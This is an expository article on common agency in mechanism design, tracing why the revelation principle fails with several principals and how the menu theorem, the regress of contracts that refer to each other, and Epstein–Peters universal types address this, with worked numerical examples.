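# The menu theorem for common agency games and the limits of the revelation principle

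## Before 1990: contracts with one principal, and the common agency model

In common agency, several parties, called principals, each offer a contract to the same agent to influence what he does. For example, two lobbies may court the same minister, or two manufacturers may sell their goods through the same shop. Common agency is part of mechanism design, the branch of game theory about choosing the rules of a game when the players have private information. When there is only one principal, economists use a theorem called the revelation principle, which lets them ignore nearly every possible contract. The principle fails when there is more than one principal. Since about 2001, economists have usually relied instead on the menu theorem, under which it is enough to study principals who offer lists of contracts and let the agent pick.

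A principal designs a contract and commits to it. (Papers in the field mostly use "she" for a principal and "he" for the agent.) The agent's type, written θ, is what he privately knows about his preferences before anyone offers him a contract, such as how much a second bottle of wine is worth to him. The principal knows only how likely each type is.

A mechanism consists of a message space M, the set of messages the agent may send, and a rule φ that assigns a contract to each message. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, credits the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described markets and other institutions as systems for exchanging messages. A message can be anything, such as a bid, a ticked box or a long letter. In a direct mechanism, the message space is the set of types, so the agent reports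 a type and may lie. If no type gains by lying, the mechanism is incentive compatible.

Predictions about behaviour come from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has two requirements here. Each type of agent must send a message that is best for him in every mechanism the principal could offer, including those she does not offer. The principal must choose the mechanism that is best for her, given how the agent would respond to each one. The first requirement rules out empty threats. For example, a buyer cannot get a lower price by threatening to refuse a deal that he would in fact accept.

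### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which the agent reports his type truthfully and every type gets the same outcome as in that equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, several economists extended it independently in the late 1970s, and Roger Myerson developed the most general form in papers up to 1986.

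The proof starts from an equilibrium in which type θ sends the message m(θ) and receives φ(m(θ)). Suppose the agent instead reports a type to the principal, who applies this strategy for him and gives him φ(m(θ′)) if he reports θ′. If he reports truthfully, he gets the same as before. If he falsely reports θ′, he gets something he could have had in the original mechanism by sending m(θ′), which he chose not to do. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal, and the outcome is unchanged. Myerson (2007) summarized the argument in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, as "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

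Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, describe the same proof as pruning. The principal deletes every option that no type chooses, then labels each remaining option with the type or types that choose it. Deleting an option nobody takes cannot change what anybody takes, at least while the agent is the only other player. (With a rival principal in the game it can, and the revelation principle breaks at this step among others.)

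A seller with two possible buyers makes the steps concrete. Each unit costs her $2 to produce, and the buyer is equally likely to be of either type. He values the goods as follows:

| Buyer's type | One unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10 | $11 | $11 |
| High | $15 | $24 | $25 |

Suppose the seller offers a catalogue with three packages: one unit for $10, two for $19 and three for $40. The low type takes one unit and breaks even. The high type gains $5 from either of the smaller packages and takes two units, by the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Neither type takes three. The seller can turn the catalogue into a direct mechanism by composing it with the buyer's strategy, which drops the $40 package and labels each of the others with the type that chooses it. A buyer who reports "low" then gets one unit for $10, and a buyer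 who reports "high" gets two for $19.

These prices are also the best the seller can do. If she knew the buyer's type, she would charge the high type the full $24 for two units. Because she doesn't, he would respond to that price by claiming to be the low type and buying one unit, which gives him a surplus of $5. To prevent this, she must leave him $5 when he buys two units, so she can charge at most $19 for them. Her expected profit is ½(10 − 2) + ½(19 − 4) = $11.50. Ignoring the low type and charging $24 for two units would bring only $10, and giving the low type a larger package would force her to leave the high type a larger surplus. By the revelation principle, no other selling procedure, including coupons, haggling and lotteries, has an equilibrium that earns her more than $11.50.

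The seller can get the same result as the direct mechanism without asking buyers to declare their type, by posting prices, $10 for one unit and $19 for two, and letting the buyer choose a quantity. This is the taxation principle, which Martimort and Stole credit to Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Charles Rochet; Rochet's paper is *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985). If a direct mechanism gives type θ the quantity q(θ) at the price p(θ), the price schedule is P(q) = p(θ⁻¹(q)), where θ⁻¹(q) is a type that buys q. If two types buy the same quantity, they must pay the same price, since otherwise the one who pays more would imitate the other.

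*Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states that a mechanism is truthful if and only if there is a menu from which each type's assigned outcome is a best choice for that type. A type may have more than one best choice, so a menu also needs a tie-breaking rule to determine the outcome. *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (2026), which applies this result to rewards for referring others to a health programme, allows that rule to be random.

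### What the principle is good for

Without the revelation principle, an economist looking for the best mechanism would have to compare all message spaces and all rules, a collection with no useful structure. The principle reduces this search to an ordinary constrained optimisation problem, in which she maximises the principal's payoff over direct mechanisms such that no type gains by misreporting or does worse than by staying away. She can then use the taxation principle to convert the solution into a tariff or a price list.

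In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. Each value has probability one half, and neither trader knows the other's value. Trade would benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. If a mediator asks for the values and splits the difference, a seller whose value is $0 has a reason to lie, because he expects $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Myerson writes down the incentive and participation constraints for plans that treat the two sides alike. He finds that when one trader is eager and the other reluctant, trade can happen with probability at most 5/6, so at least one encounter in twelve ends without a trade that would have benefited both. Since the revelation principle covers every procedure, no form of bargaining that treats the two sides alike can remove this loss.

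The revelation principle has a gap even with one principal. The direct mechanism reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism, but it may also have equilibria that the original lacked. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the principal judges each mechanism by the equilibrium she likes best.

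His proof uses two agents with two types each, who both want to tell the truth if the other does and to lie if the other lies. Under the direct mechanism, both agents lying is an equilibrium that is bad for the principal. She can eliminate it by adding a third message that each agent prefers to lying, whatever the other does. Once lying is ruled out, each agent prefers telling the truth to sending the third message. A direct mechanism has only as many messages as types, so it can't include the third one. Whitmeyer shows that if the principal can use unrestricted money payments, and each agent's values are private and independent of the others', she can get arbitrarily close to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful. With a single agent, the problem arises only when a type is indifferent between options. The seller above could break the tie by charging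 $18.99 for two units, so that the high type strictly prefers that package.

### Several principals, one agent

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the problem with several principals in three papers. *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (1985) examines competing firms that delegate part of their marketing to the same agent. In one equilibrium, each firm sets the cartel price and pays the agent a commission, without any agreement among the firms. The firms in effect sell their businesses to the agent, who then has reason to protect their joint profit.

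A year later, *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presented the general model. The agent takes an action that no principal can see. The action determines the probabilities of outcomes that all the principals can see, so each principal promises the agent a payment for each outcome. The agent cares only about the sum of these promises. In equilibrium, the principals together induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost. If a cheaper total scheme would produce the same action, any one principal could bring it about by adjusting her own promises, and she would keep the entire saving. However, the action itself is efficient only if the principals, acting as one, could have induced the ideal action as cheaply as if they could see it.

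Bernheim and Whinston's other 1986 paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, drops the hidden action. Bidders who know each other's preferences offer an auctioneer payments for each decision he might take, and he takes the one that pays him most. The equilibria can be inefficient. In the paper's example, bidder A values two objects at 6 and 5, and the pair at 8, while bidder B values them at 5 and 6, and the pair at 7. Total value is highest, at 12, when each gets the object he prefers. But in one equilibrium both bid 7 for the pair and nothing for either object alone, and A wins the pair, which is worth 8 to him. A cannot gain by bidding only for the object he prefers, because he would have to offer 7 for something worth 6 to him. The equilibrium is efficient if bids reflect the bidders' relative preferences over all the alternatives.

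The word "menu" in that title means something different from "menu" in the menu theorem. In the theorem's terms, a bidder's list of payments, one for each decision, is a single contract, and so a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A menu in the theorem's sense would contain several such lists, and the agent would pick one of them before or along with his decision.

Bernheim and Whinston also distinguished delegated from intrinsic common agency by the source of the agent's power to decide. Agency is delegated when the principals gave him that power, as manufacturers do when they appoint the same broker. It is intrinsic when he had the power anyway, as a firm does when both a state and the federal government tax it. Later authors kept the terms but defined them by which offers the agent may accept. Under this definition, which is now standard, an agent must accept all offers or none if agency is intrinsic,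 and may accept any subset if it is delegated. In *Market Participation under Delegated and Intrinsic Common Agency Games*, Martimort and Stole (2008) apply this definition to a consumer facing two sellers and find that competition is more intense when agency is delegated.

The applications are easy to state:

- Lobbying: interest groups promise a policymaker rewards that depend on his decision, which Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, treat as delegated common agency.
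- Lending: a farmer answers to his landlord and to his creditors at the same time.
- Retailing: one shop sells the products of competing manufacturers.

### Timing, equilibrium and what a contract may mention

Neither of the 1986 models gives the agent a private type. Later work put it in, and Pavan and Calzolari (2010), in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, describe a version that covers nearly all the variants with simultaneous offers:

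1. The agent learns his type θ.
2. Each of the n principals, independently and at the same moment, offers him a mechanism: principal i chooses a message space Mᵢ and a rule φᵢ.
3. The agent sees all the mechanisms and sends one private message mᵢ to each principal.
4. The messages fix the contracts. If the agent still has an action to take, such as a vote on a policy, he takes it, and the contracts determine what each principal does in return.

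Participation needs no separate stage in the delegated version, because every mechanism can include a "no trade" contract.

The equilibrium concept extends the one for a single principal to several principals. The agent's strategy is a function m(θ, φ₁, …, φₙ). For every type and every possible collection of offers, his messages must maximise his payoff V(φ₁(m₁), …, φₙ(mₙ), θ); economists call such a strategy a continuation equilibrium. Each principal's mechanism must then maximise her expected payoff, given her rivals' mechanisms and how the agent would respond if she changed her own. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng 2026) uses essentially the same definition. The important change from the one-principal case is that what the agent tells principal 1 may depend on what principal 2 has offered him.

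The terms a principal can put in a contract depend on the application. Lobbies can all tie their rewards to the same public decision. In the 2001 model of Martimort and Stole, by contrast, each principal controls her own variables, such as the quantity and price of her good, and cannot contract over a rival's. Pavan and Calzolari treat the set of feasible contracts as fixed by the environment, so a principal cannot enlarge it.

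In the standard models, a principal cannot write a contract that refers to another principal's contract, or a mechanism that refers to another's mechanism. She may reward the agent for something he does with a rival if the environment allows it, but she may not promise "five per cent below whatever my competitor has offered". She also does not communicate with the other principals. For her terms to change when a rival's offer changes, she has to give the agent a choice of messages and rely on him to send a different one.

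## The 1980s and 1990s: why asking only for the agent's type loses equilibria

The proof of the revelation principle reduces the agent's strategy to a list with one contract for each type. In common agency, the same type may send principal 1 different messages depending on principal 2's offer, which such a list cannot record.

Yamashita's *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents* explains the failure in terms of information. A principal might want to act differently if she could learn what her rivals had offered, so she has a reason to ask the agent about their offers as well as his type. Asking leads to an infinite regress, since the rivals' mechanisms may contain the same question. Economists worked out the problem gradually between 1982 and 1997, and several early examples concern related models rather than common agency itself.

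### From Myerson to Peck

Roger Myerson's 1982 article *Optimal Coordination Mechanisms in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* is best known for its general version of the revelation principle with one principal, but about a third of it deals with several principals. Each principal has her own agents, like the owner of a corporation with her own managers. No agent deals with two principals, but what happens in one corporation can affect the people in another. Myerson let each principal choose only among direct mechanisms that her agents would answer truthfully, given the mechanisms in the other corporations. He showed that this game may have no equilibrium.

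Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, restate his example. There are two principals with one agent each, and each agent is equally likely to be of type α or type β. Each principal chooses action a, b or c. The table gives the principal's payoff first and her agent's second:

| Principal's action | Agent is α | Agent is β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6, 1 | 0, z |
| b | 0, z | 6, 1 |
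| c | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

The number z depends on what the other corporation's principal chooses. For agent 1, z is 1 if principal 2 chooses c and 2 otherwise. For agent 2, z is 2 if principal 1 chooses c and 1 otherwise.

Each principal would like to choose a for type α and b for type β, which would earn her 6. If z is 1, her agent has no reason to lie, because he gets 1 from either action. If there is any chance that z is 2, he gains by misreporting, and the best she can do is ignore his report and choose c, which earns her 5. Suppose principal 2 always chooses c. Agent 1 is then truthful, so principal 1 uses a and b. This makes agent 2 truthful as well, so principal 2 wants to switch from c to a and b. But once she does, agent 1 starts to lie and principal 1 switches to c. Agent 2 then lies too, so principal 2 returns to c and the cycle repeats.

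Myerson proposed a weaker concept, quasi-equilibrium, as a remedy. Under this concept, a deviation doesn't count if the deviating principal's agents would stop being truthful after an arbitrarily small change in the rival's mechanism. A quasi-equilibrium always exists when the numbers of types and actions are finite. As Martimort and Stole point out, Myerson did not say what his example meant for the revelation principle. The example shows that a rival can make a truthful mechanism untruthful, but not that direct mechanisms lose any outcome that other mechanisms could produce.

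The principle mostly holds when each agent sees only his own principal's offer. Forges and colleagues study such a game, in which principals may use any mechanism, and find that every equilibrium outcome remains one when principals may use only direct mechanisms, provided that in each corporation either all combinations of types are possible or the agents take no hidden actions. Yamashita cites a similar, earlier result by Esther Gal-Or, who in 1991 studied two retailers, each with an exclusive contract with its own manufacturer. The principle holds there if each manufacturer sees only the contract that his own retailer offers. In both cases the agent has no market information to report.

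Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, credits Michael Katz and Preston McAfee with first noticing the basic problem. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) studies agents who play a game against each other on behalf of their principals. He asks whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still commit an agent to a course of action. He argues that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary agency problem and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also commit him in his dealings with the other agents.

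McAfee (1993), in *Mechanism Design by Competing Sellers*, models a market with many sellers and buyers, in which anyone who fails to trade may try again later. He finds an equilibrium in which all the sellers hold identical auctions and the buyers choose among them at random. His remark that mattered for the revelation principle was that a buyer who has seen every seller's mechanism knows more than his own valuation.

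Martimort and Stole gave the first counterexample for common agency proper in an unpublished note in May 1993. They expanded the note over the following years and published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2002. Meanwhile, James Peck independently reached similar conclusions in a model with several consumers.

The example in Peck (1997), in *A Note on Competing Mechanisms and the Revelation Principle*, has three consumers, one each of types a, b and c, and two firms with one unit each to dispose of. Each consumer knows her own type, sees both firms' mechanisms and goes to one firm. Type a has no use for firm 1's product, type b values it at $1.50, and type c values it at x dollars, where x is between 2.5 and 6. Firm 1 asks its visitors for their types and applies these rules:

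| Reports at firm 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One visitor, any report | She buys for $2 |
| a and b | The visitor who reported b buys for $1 |
| c and one or two different reports | The visitor who reported c buys for $2 |
| Any report made twice or more | Nobody buys |

Firm 2 chooses at random among four mechanisms, two of which matter here. In the first, it paints its unit in type b's favourite colour and gives it free to someone who reports being type b. Type b therefore goes to firm 2, while a and c go to firm 1, where c claims to be b and pays $1 instead of $2.

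In the second, firm 2 destroys its unit. Types a and b then have nothing to gain at either firm, and each goes to firm 1 with probability ½. Lying is now risky for c, because if b has also come to firm 1, there will be two reports of b and nobody will buy. Telling the truth gives c a surplus of x − 2 for certain. Claiming to be b gives her x − 2 with probability ¼ (when she is alone), x − 1 with probability ¼ (when only a has come) and nothing with probability ½. Telling the truth is therefore better for her whenever x is above 2.5.

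Suppose firm 1 tries to get the same results from a mechanism that c answers truthfully. If a and c visit, c must pay $1 when firm 2 has chosen the first mechanism and $2 when it has chosen the second. But firm 1 receives the same two reports, a and c, in both cases, so it cannot charge different prices. In the original mechanism, firm 1 could learn about firm 2's choice only from c's lie.

Peck notes that the example needs firm 2 to randomise. If neither firm randomises over mechanisms, the firms can predict everything consumers learn from the announcements, and both can switch to direct mechanisms together without changing any outcome. One firm may still be unable to switch alone, since the other may use a mechanism in which consumers report what kind of mechanism the first is using. Peck also takes the firms' mechanisms as given and checks only the consumers' incentives, so the example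 does not show whether profit-seeking firms would choose these mechanisms.

### The agent can coordinate the principals

Martimort and Stole give three reasons why the one-principal proof fails when there are several principals. The simplest is that the agent can correlate the principals' actions, which the principals can't do themselves because they don't communicate.

Peters (2000), in *Negotiation and Take it or Leave it in Common Agency*, gives an example that he calls trivial. Two principals each have two actions, A and B. Each principal gets 5 if both take A, 1 if both take B, and 0 if they take different actions. The agent always gets 0. Suppose each principal offers him the menu {A, B}, and he tosses a coin, choosing A from both menus on heads and B from both on tails. Each principal then gets 3 on average. If one of them removes an option from her menu, the agent chooses mismatched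 actions, which leaves her with 0. He is willing to do this because he is indifferent among all outcomes.

The agent has no private information in this game, so a direct mechanism is a single action. If the principals choose actions separately, then in equilibrium they both take A, both take B, or randomise independently. When they randomise, each takes A with probability 1/6 and earns 5/6. No equilibrium gives them an average of 3, and independent randomising cannot make them always match while sometimes taking A and sometimes B.

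An average of 3 is worse for the principals than the 5 they get when both take A, but the example is still a problem for the revelation principle, which is supposed to preserve every equilibrium outcome, good or bad. Martimort and Stole regard this failure as minor, since an economist can repair it by adding a random signal to the agent's type. In Peters's game, each principal would ask the agent how the coin landed and take A for heads and B for tails. Even if the agent always answered truthfully, neither principal could gain by deviating, because one who always took A would match the other only half the time and earn 2.5.

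The randomness can also come from the principals. In another of Peters's examples, each principal tosses a coin to decide whether to add a worthless third action to her menu. The agent takes the good action from both principals if their menus match and the mediocre one from both if they differ. He never tosses a coin himself, and he never chooses the third action, whose presence or absence serves only as a signal.

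### A principal may want the agent to lie to her rival

The proof for one principal assumes that an agent who is indifferent between lying and telling the truth tells the truth. This assumption is harmless when the principal who designed the mechanism is the only one. A second principal may prefer that the agent lie to the first, and she can adjust her own offer so that he does.

Martimort and Stole (2001), in *Common Agency Equilibria with Discrete Mechanisms and Discrete Types*, show this in a model with two sellers and a buyer who must deal with both or neither. If he buys q₁ from seller 1 and q₂ from seller 2 and pays t in total, his utility is

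U = θ(q₁ + q₂) − ½(q₁² + q₂²) − λq₁q₂ − t.

The buyer's type θ is either high or low. The goods are substitutes if λ is positive and complements if it is negative. Both sellers have the same constant unit cost, and each offers a direct mechanism consisting of two packages, a large one for the high type and a small one for the low type. Martimort and Stole find that when the goods are substitutes, the game has no truthful equilibrium in pure strategies, because each seller wants to induce the buyer to lie to the other.

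The utility function shows how a seller would do this. One more unit of good 1 is worth θ − q₁ − λq₂ to the buyer, so with substitutes he values it more if he has less of good 2. Suppose he is the high type and truthfully takes the large package from both sellers. Seller 2 will have raised the price of her large package until he barely prefers it to her small one. If seller 1 makes her own large package slightly larger, the buyer values good 2 less, so he switches to seller 2's small package by claiming to be the low type. The switch increases what he will pay for each further unit of good 1 by λ times the difference between seller 2's two quantities. If seller 1's package was the right size for a truthful buyer, its last unit was worth what it cost her, so the extra units now bring in more than they cost. If it was the wrong size, she already had a reason to change it. Seller 2 can do the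 same to seller 1, so no pair of truthful mechanisms is stable.

When the goods are instead complements, a high type who takes the small package from one seller has less use for the other's good, so he may want to understate his type to both. The sellers can set their prices so that they only need to deter this double lie, which is the same constraint a single merged seller would face. Truthful equilibria therefore exist, and one of them has the quantities a merged seller would choose.

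These results are for two types, non-random contracts and pure strategies. In this setting, the problem with substitutes comes from restricting sellers to two packages. Martimort and Stole find that equilibria with no truthful direct counterpart may exist once sellers can use mechanisms with more messages than there are types. Quasi-equilibria, Myerson's weaker notion, also exist.

### Unused options can deter a rival

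Martimort and Stole consider one more failure the most significant economically, and the one that they meet most often in their own research. It arises from the pruning step of the one-principal proof, since an option that no type chooses may be what keeps a rival from making a different offer. (Later writers call such an option a latent contract, and have looked for it in markets such as lending.)

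To isolate this effect, Martimort and Stole use a game without private information. Each of two principals controls an action, A, B or C, and contracts cannot include lotteries over these actions. The payoffs in each cell are those of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order:

| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: A** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
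| **Principal 1: B** | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1: C** | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose both principals offer the menu {B, C}. The agent gets 1 if he takes B from both and 0 from any other combination, so he takes B from both and everyone gets 1. To see whether principal 2 can do better, hold principal 1's menu at {B, C} and go through the alternatives:

| Principal 2 offers | The agent takes from 1 and 2 | Principal 2 gets |
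|---|---|---|
| {B} or {B, C} | B and B | 1 |
| {C} | B or C, and C | 0 |
| Any menu that includes A | C and A | −1 |

If principal 2 offers A, the agent combines it with C from principal 1, because this gives him 10, the most he can get in the game. Principal 2 would then lose 1, so she doesn't offer A. The game is symmetric, so principal 1 doesn't offer A either, and the menus {B, C} are an equilibrium.

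Now restrict the principals to direct mechanisms. With only one type there is nothing for the agent to report, so each principal commits to a single action. If principal 1 commits to B, principal 2 will offer A and get 2, since the agent can no longer answer with C. The outcome (B, B) is therefore not an equilibrium. The best reply to A is C, which pays 5, and the best replies to C are B and C, which both pay 0. The only pair of single actions that are best replies to each other is (C, C), where everyone gets 0. Of the two outcomes that Martimort and Stole compare, (B, B) and (C, C), only the second survives. (The principals could also randomise. If each plays A with probability 1/12, B with probability 5/12 and C with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing, but each earns only 5/12.)

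Two messages are enough to restore (B, B). Each principal can commit to choose B after the first message and C after the second, which in effect means "your rival has offered A". The agent does better by using these messages correctly. If the rival has chosen B, the agent gets 1 from the first message and 0 from the second. If the rival has chosen A, the agent gets 2 from the first and 10 from the second.

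A principal who deletes C from her menu loses nothing as long as her rival's offer stays the same. If principal 1 offers {B, C}, principal 2 earns 1 whether she offers {B} or {B, C}. So the revelation principle still works for finding one principal's best reply to a given offer, and Martimort and Stole use it for that purpose. But once principal 2 has reduced her menu to {B}, principal 1 can offer A without risking C, and will earn 2. Restricting principals to direct mechanisms can also add equilibria that richer mechanisms would not allow.

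Peters distinguishes this game from Peck's example, which involves outcomes that no combination of truthful direct mechanisms can produce. In the A, B, C game, direct mechanisms can produce (B, B), since each principal need only choose B, but they cannot make it an equilibrium.

### What if principals can offer lotteries?

In a footnote, Peters reports an objection from the economist Sergei Severinov. If contracts can include lotteries, the menus {B, C} are no longer an equilibrium.

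Suppose principal 1 offers {B, C} and principal 2 offers a single lottery, which gives A with probability p and B otherwise. If the agent takes B from principal 1, he expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If he takes C, he expects 10p. He therefore takes B if 10p < 1 + p, which holds when p < 1/9. Principal 2 then also expects 1 + p, which is more than the 1 she gets in the supposed equilibrium. She can therefore gain by offering A with a small probability, even though the threat of C deters her from offering it with certainty.

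The deviating principal gains little with these payoffs, since she can earn at most just under 10/9. Peters uses a variant of the table in which the agent gets 3 instead of 10 from combining C with A. With that payoff, the agent stays with B for any p below ½, and the deviating principal can earn almost 1.5. If the agent gets R from that combination, he stays with B for any p below 1/(R − 1), so making the threat more attractive to him reduces the principal's gain but never eliminates it.

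Adding an even lottery between A and C to both principals' menus does not restore (B, B), although it works as a deterrent when only one principal offers it. If principal 1 offers the lottery alongside B, the agent is indifferent between the two while principal 2 chooses B. Once principal 2 gives A any positive probability p, the agent expects 1 + 4.5p from the lottery and only 1 + p from B, so he switches to the lottery and principal 2's expected payoff falls to 0. But both principals need this protection, and if both menus contain the lottery, the agent takes it from both because it gives him 5.25 on average. Peters's footnote does not cover richer menus of this kind, so it shows only that {B, C} fails.

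Martimort and Stole explicitly rule out lotteries because a court may find it hard to verify whether a principal randomised as she promised. This assumption is reasonable for many contracts. A buyer could check that a seller delivered the promised quantity, but he would have trouble proving that she had used the wrong odds. Under this assumption, the example refutes the claim that direct mechanisms reproduce every equilibrium outcome. If courts can enforce lotteries, however, the example no longer refutes it, and evidence for the third failure has to come from other games.

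One such game is in Peters's 2000 paper. Each principal has two actions, and the agent gets 0 whatever they do. The table shows only the principals' payoffs:

| | Principal 2: a | Principal 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: a** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Principal 1: b** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

Action b is better for each principal whatever the other does, so if they commit to single actions, both choose b and each gets 3. But if both offer the menu {a, b}, there is an equilibrium in which the agent takes a from principal 1 and b from principal 2, which leaves both principals worse off, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Neither gains by changing her offer, because the agent would then take a from the other principal, and the one who deviated would get at most 1.

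Peters excludes lotteries from this game for simplicity, but allowing them would make no difference. A principal who offers a lottery between a and b still gets at most 1 while the agent takes a from her rival. Even a tiny probability can trigger this response, because the agent loses nothing by it. The equilibrium therefore depends entirely on his indifference. If he even slightly preferred b, he would take b from every menu that included it, and the threat would disappear. His threat is more credible in the A, B, C game, because he gets 10 by carrying it out.

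## 1993–1999: infinite regress and a universal language for describing contracts

An ordinary direct mechanism loses equilibria because the agent knows what the rival has offered but cannot report it. The obvious fix is to ask him to report his market information as well as his type.

This repair works in the example Peck used against the revelation principle. Firm 2 has only four mechanisms there, so firm 1 can list them and ask each visitor her type and which one she has seen. Firm 1 then plays the visitor's old strategy for her. If type c reports that firm 2 has painted its unit for b, firm 1 treats her as if she had claimed to be b. If she reports that firm 2 has destroyed its unit, firm 1 treats her as c. Lying about firm 2's choice now carries the same risk for her as lying about her type did before, so she reports honestly and the outcomes are unchanged.

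The example is easy to repair because firm 1 can write its list in advance. Firm 2 asks its visitors only for their types, so nothing on the list depends on how firm 1 asks its questions. In general, though, principal 2 may also want to ask the agent what principal 1 has offered.

### The regress

Suppose two principals each have two actions, and the agent has two possible types. A principal who asks only for the type has four possible rules, since she can assign either action to either type. To report his type and which of the four rules the rival is using, the agent needs 2 × 4 = 8 messages. But a principal who accepts eight messages can use 2⁸ = 256 rules, and the agent can describe only four of them. Giving him enough messages to describe all 256 creates still more rules:

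| Round | Messages available to the agent | Rules available to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 512 | about 10¹⁵⁴ |

Each round's messages describe the previous round's rules, but they also make possible new rules that nobody can yet describe. As Peters puts it in his 1999 paper, seller 1's mechanism may depend on whether seller 2's depends on whether seller 1's depends on something, and so on.

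Peck credits Preston McAfee with pointing out the regress in 1993 and describes it as circular. An economist can't define the set of types without knowing which mechanisms are feasible, because the agent's knowledge of the mechanisms is part of his type. She also can't define the set of direct mechanisms without knowing the types, because the messages in a direct mechanism are types.

Rules that refer to each other can fail to determine an outcome. In Peck's example, two firms each try to charge slightly less than the other, but no pair of prices can satisfy both. Peters mentions two sellers who each offer whatever price the other is offering. Any price satisfies both rules if both sellers charge it, so the rules don't determine which price they will charge.

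Peck also suggests a way to avoid the regress. A firm that would have held an auction could instead ask consumers for their types and the bids they would have made. If every firm makes the same kind of change, no consumer has a reason to lie or to switch firms. But each original mechanism gets its own direct mechanism, so this does not narrow down the mechanisms that an economist has to consider. Peck also considers a shorter report, in which consumers state how likely each group of consumers is to visit the firm. This is enough if the firm's original mechanism has only one equilibrium. If it has several, consumers may choose among them according to irrelevant details of the other firms' mechanisms, and their reports may not reveal which one they have chosen.

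### Why no set of messages is large enough

A counting argument shows that even starting with an infinite set of messages cannot end the regress if the agent must be able to describe every possible rule.

Let M₁ and M₂ be the sets of messages that principals 1 and 2 accept, and suppose each principal has at least two actions. A rule for principal 2 is a function from M₂ to her actions. If M₂ has k messages, she has at least 2ᵏ rules, which is more than k. If M₁ contains a different message for each of these rules, M₁ must be larger than M₂. By the same reasoning, M₂ must be larger than M₁ if it contains a different message for each of principal 1's rules. The two sets cannot each be larger than the other, so at least one principal has too few messages to distinguish all of the other's rules.

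Infinite sets don't help, for a reason that Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century. Suppose both principals use the same infinite set M, and every rule has its own name in M. We can then define a new rule that responds to each message m with a different action from the one that the rule named m assigns to m. (If m doesn't name a rule, the new rule can assign any action.) The new rule differs from every named rule in its response to that rule's name, so it has no name in M. The same construction shows that there are always more functions from M₂ to a set of two or more actions than there are messages in M₂, so the argument also covers principals with different message sets.

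A usable language must therefore leave out some rules or give several rules the same description. Leaving out erratic rules is enough to solve the size problem. Suppose a message is a number between 0 and 1, and the principal responds with a probability of taking the first of her two actions. There are more functions from messages to probabilities than there are numbers between 0 and 1. But if the principal may use only continuous functions, in which a small change in the message changes the probability only slightly, there are exactly as many functions as numbers, because a continuous function's values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else.

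### Describing a mechanism by its payoffs

Larry Epstein and Michael Peters constructed such a language in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, circulated in 1996 and published in 1999. Pommey's lecture slides *Competing Mechanisms* (2022) describe their model, which has two principals and two agents. Each agent communicates with both principals before joining at most one of them, so the model is not common agency. It has the same regress, however, and Peters treats common agency as a more specialised case.

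Epstein and Peters describe a mechanism by the payoffs it makes possible, without mentioning its messages. Peters, in *Competing Mechanisms*, a later survey with the same title as Pommey's slides, explains the method with two sellers and one buyer. Seller 1 has mechanisms a and b, and seller 2 has mechanisms A, B and C. Seller 1 wants the buyer to tell her which mechanism seller 2 is using. With numbers in place of Peters's symbols, the buyer's payoffs are:

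| | Seller 2: A | Seller 2: B | Seller 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: a** | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| **Seller 1: b** | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The buyer first reports the most he could get, given seller 2's mechanism, if seller 1 used the mechanism that was best for the buyer. This is 10 if seller 2's mechanism is A or B and 6 if it is C, so a report of 6 identifies C, but a report of 10 doesn't distinguish A from B.

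To separate A from B, seller 1 asks how much the buyer could get if her own choice were more limited. She works out which of her mechanisms can produce each of the possible answers, 10 and 6. The answer 10 can come from a (when seller 2 uses A) or from b (when seller 2 uses B), while 6 can come only from b. The buyer then reports the most he could get from seller 2's actual mechanism if seller 1 were limited to the mechanisms that can produce 10, and again if she were limited to those that can produce 6:

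| Seller 2's mechanism | Most the buyer could get | If seller 1 is limited to a or b | If seller 1 is limited to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each row is different, so the answers identify seller 2's mechanism. A larger model may require more rounds of questions, and a complete description may be an infinite sequence of payoffs. Epstein and Peters called the resulting types universal types.

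Seller 1 asks the buyer for the most he could get under any of her mechanisms. His answer doesn't depend on which mechanism she is using or on what either seller calls her messages. If she instead asked what he expects to get from seller 2, and seller 2 was using A, his answer would depend on whether seller 1 was using a or b, so his type would change with her own mechanism. As Pommey notes, mechanisms that produce the same payoffs count as equivalent, which reduces the number of descriptions needed.

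### The universal set of mechanisms

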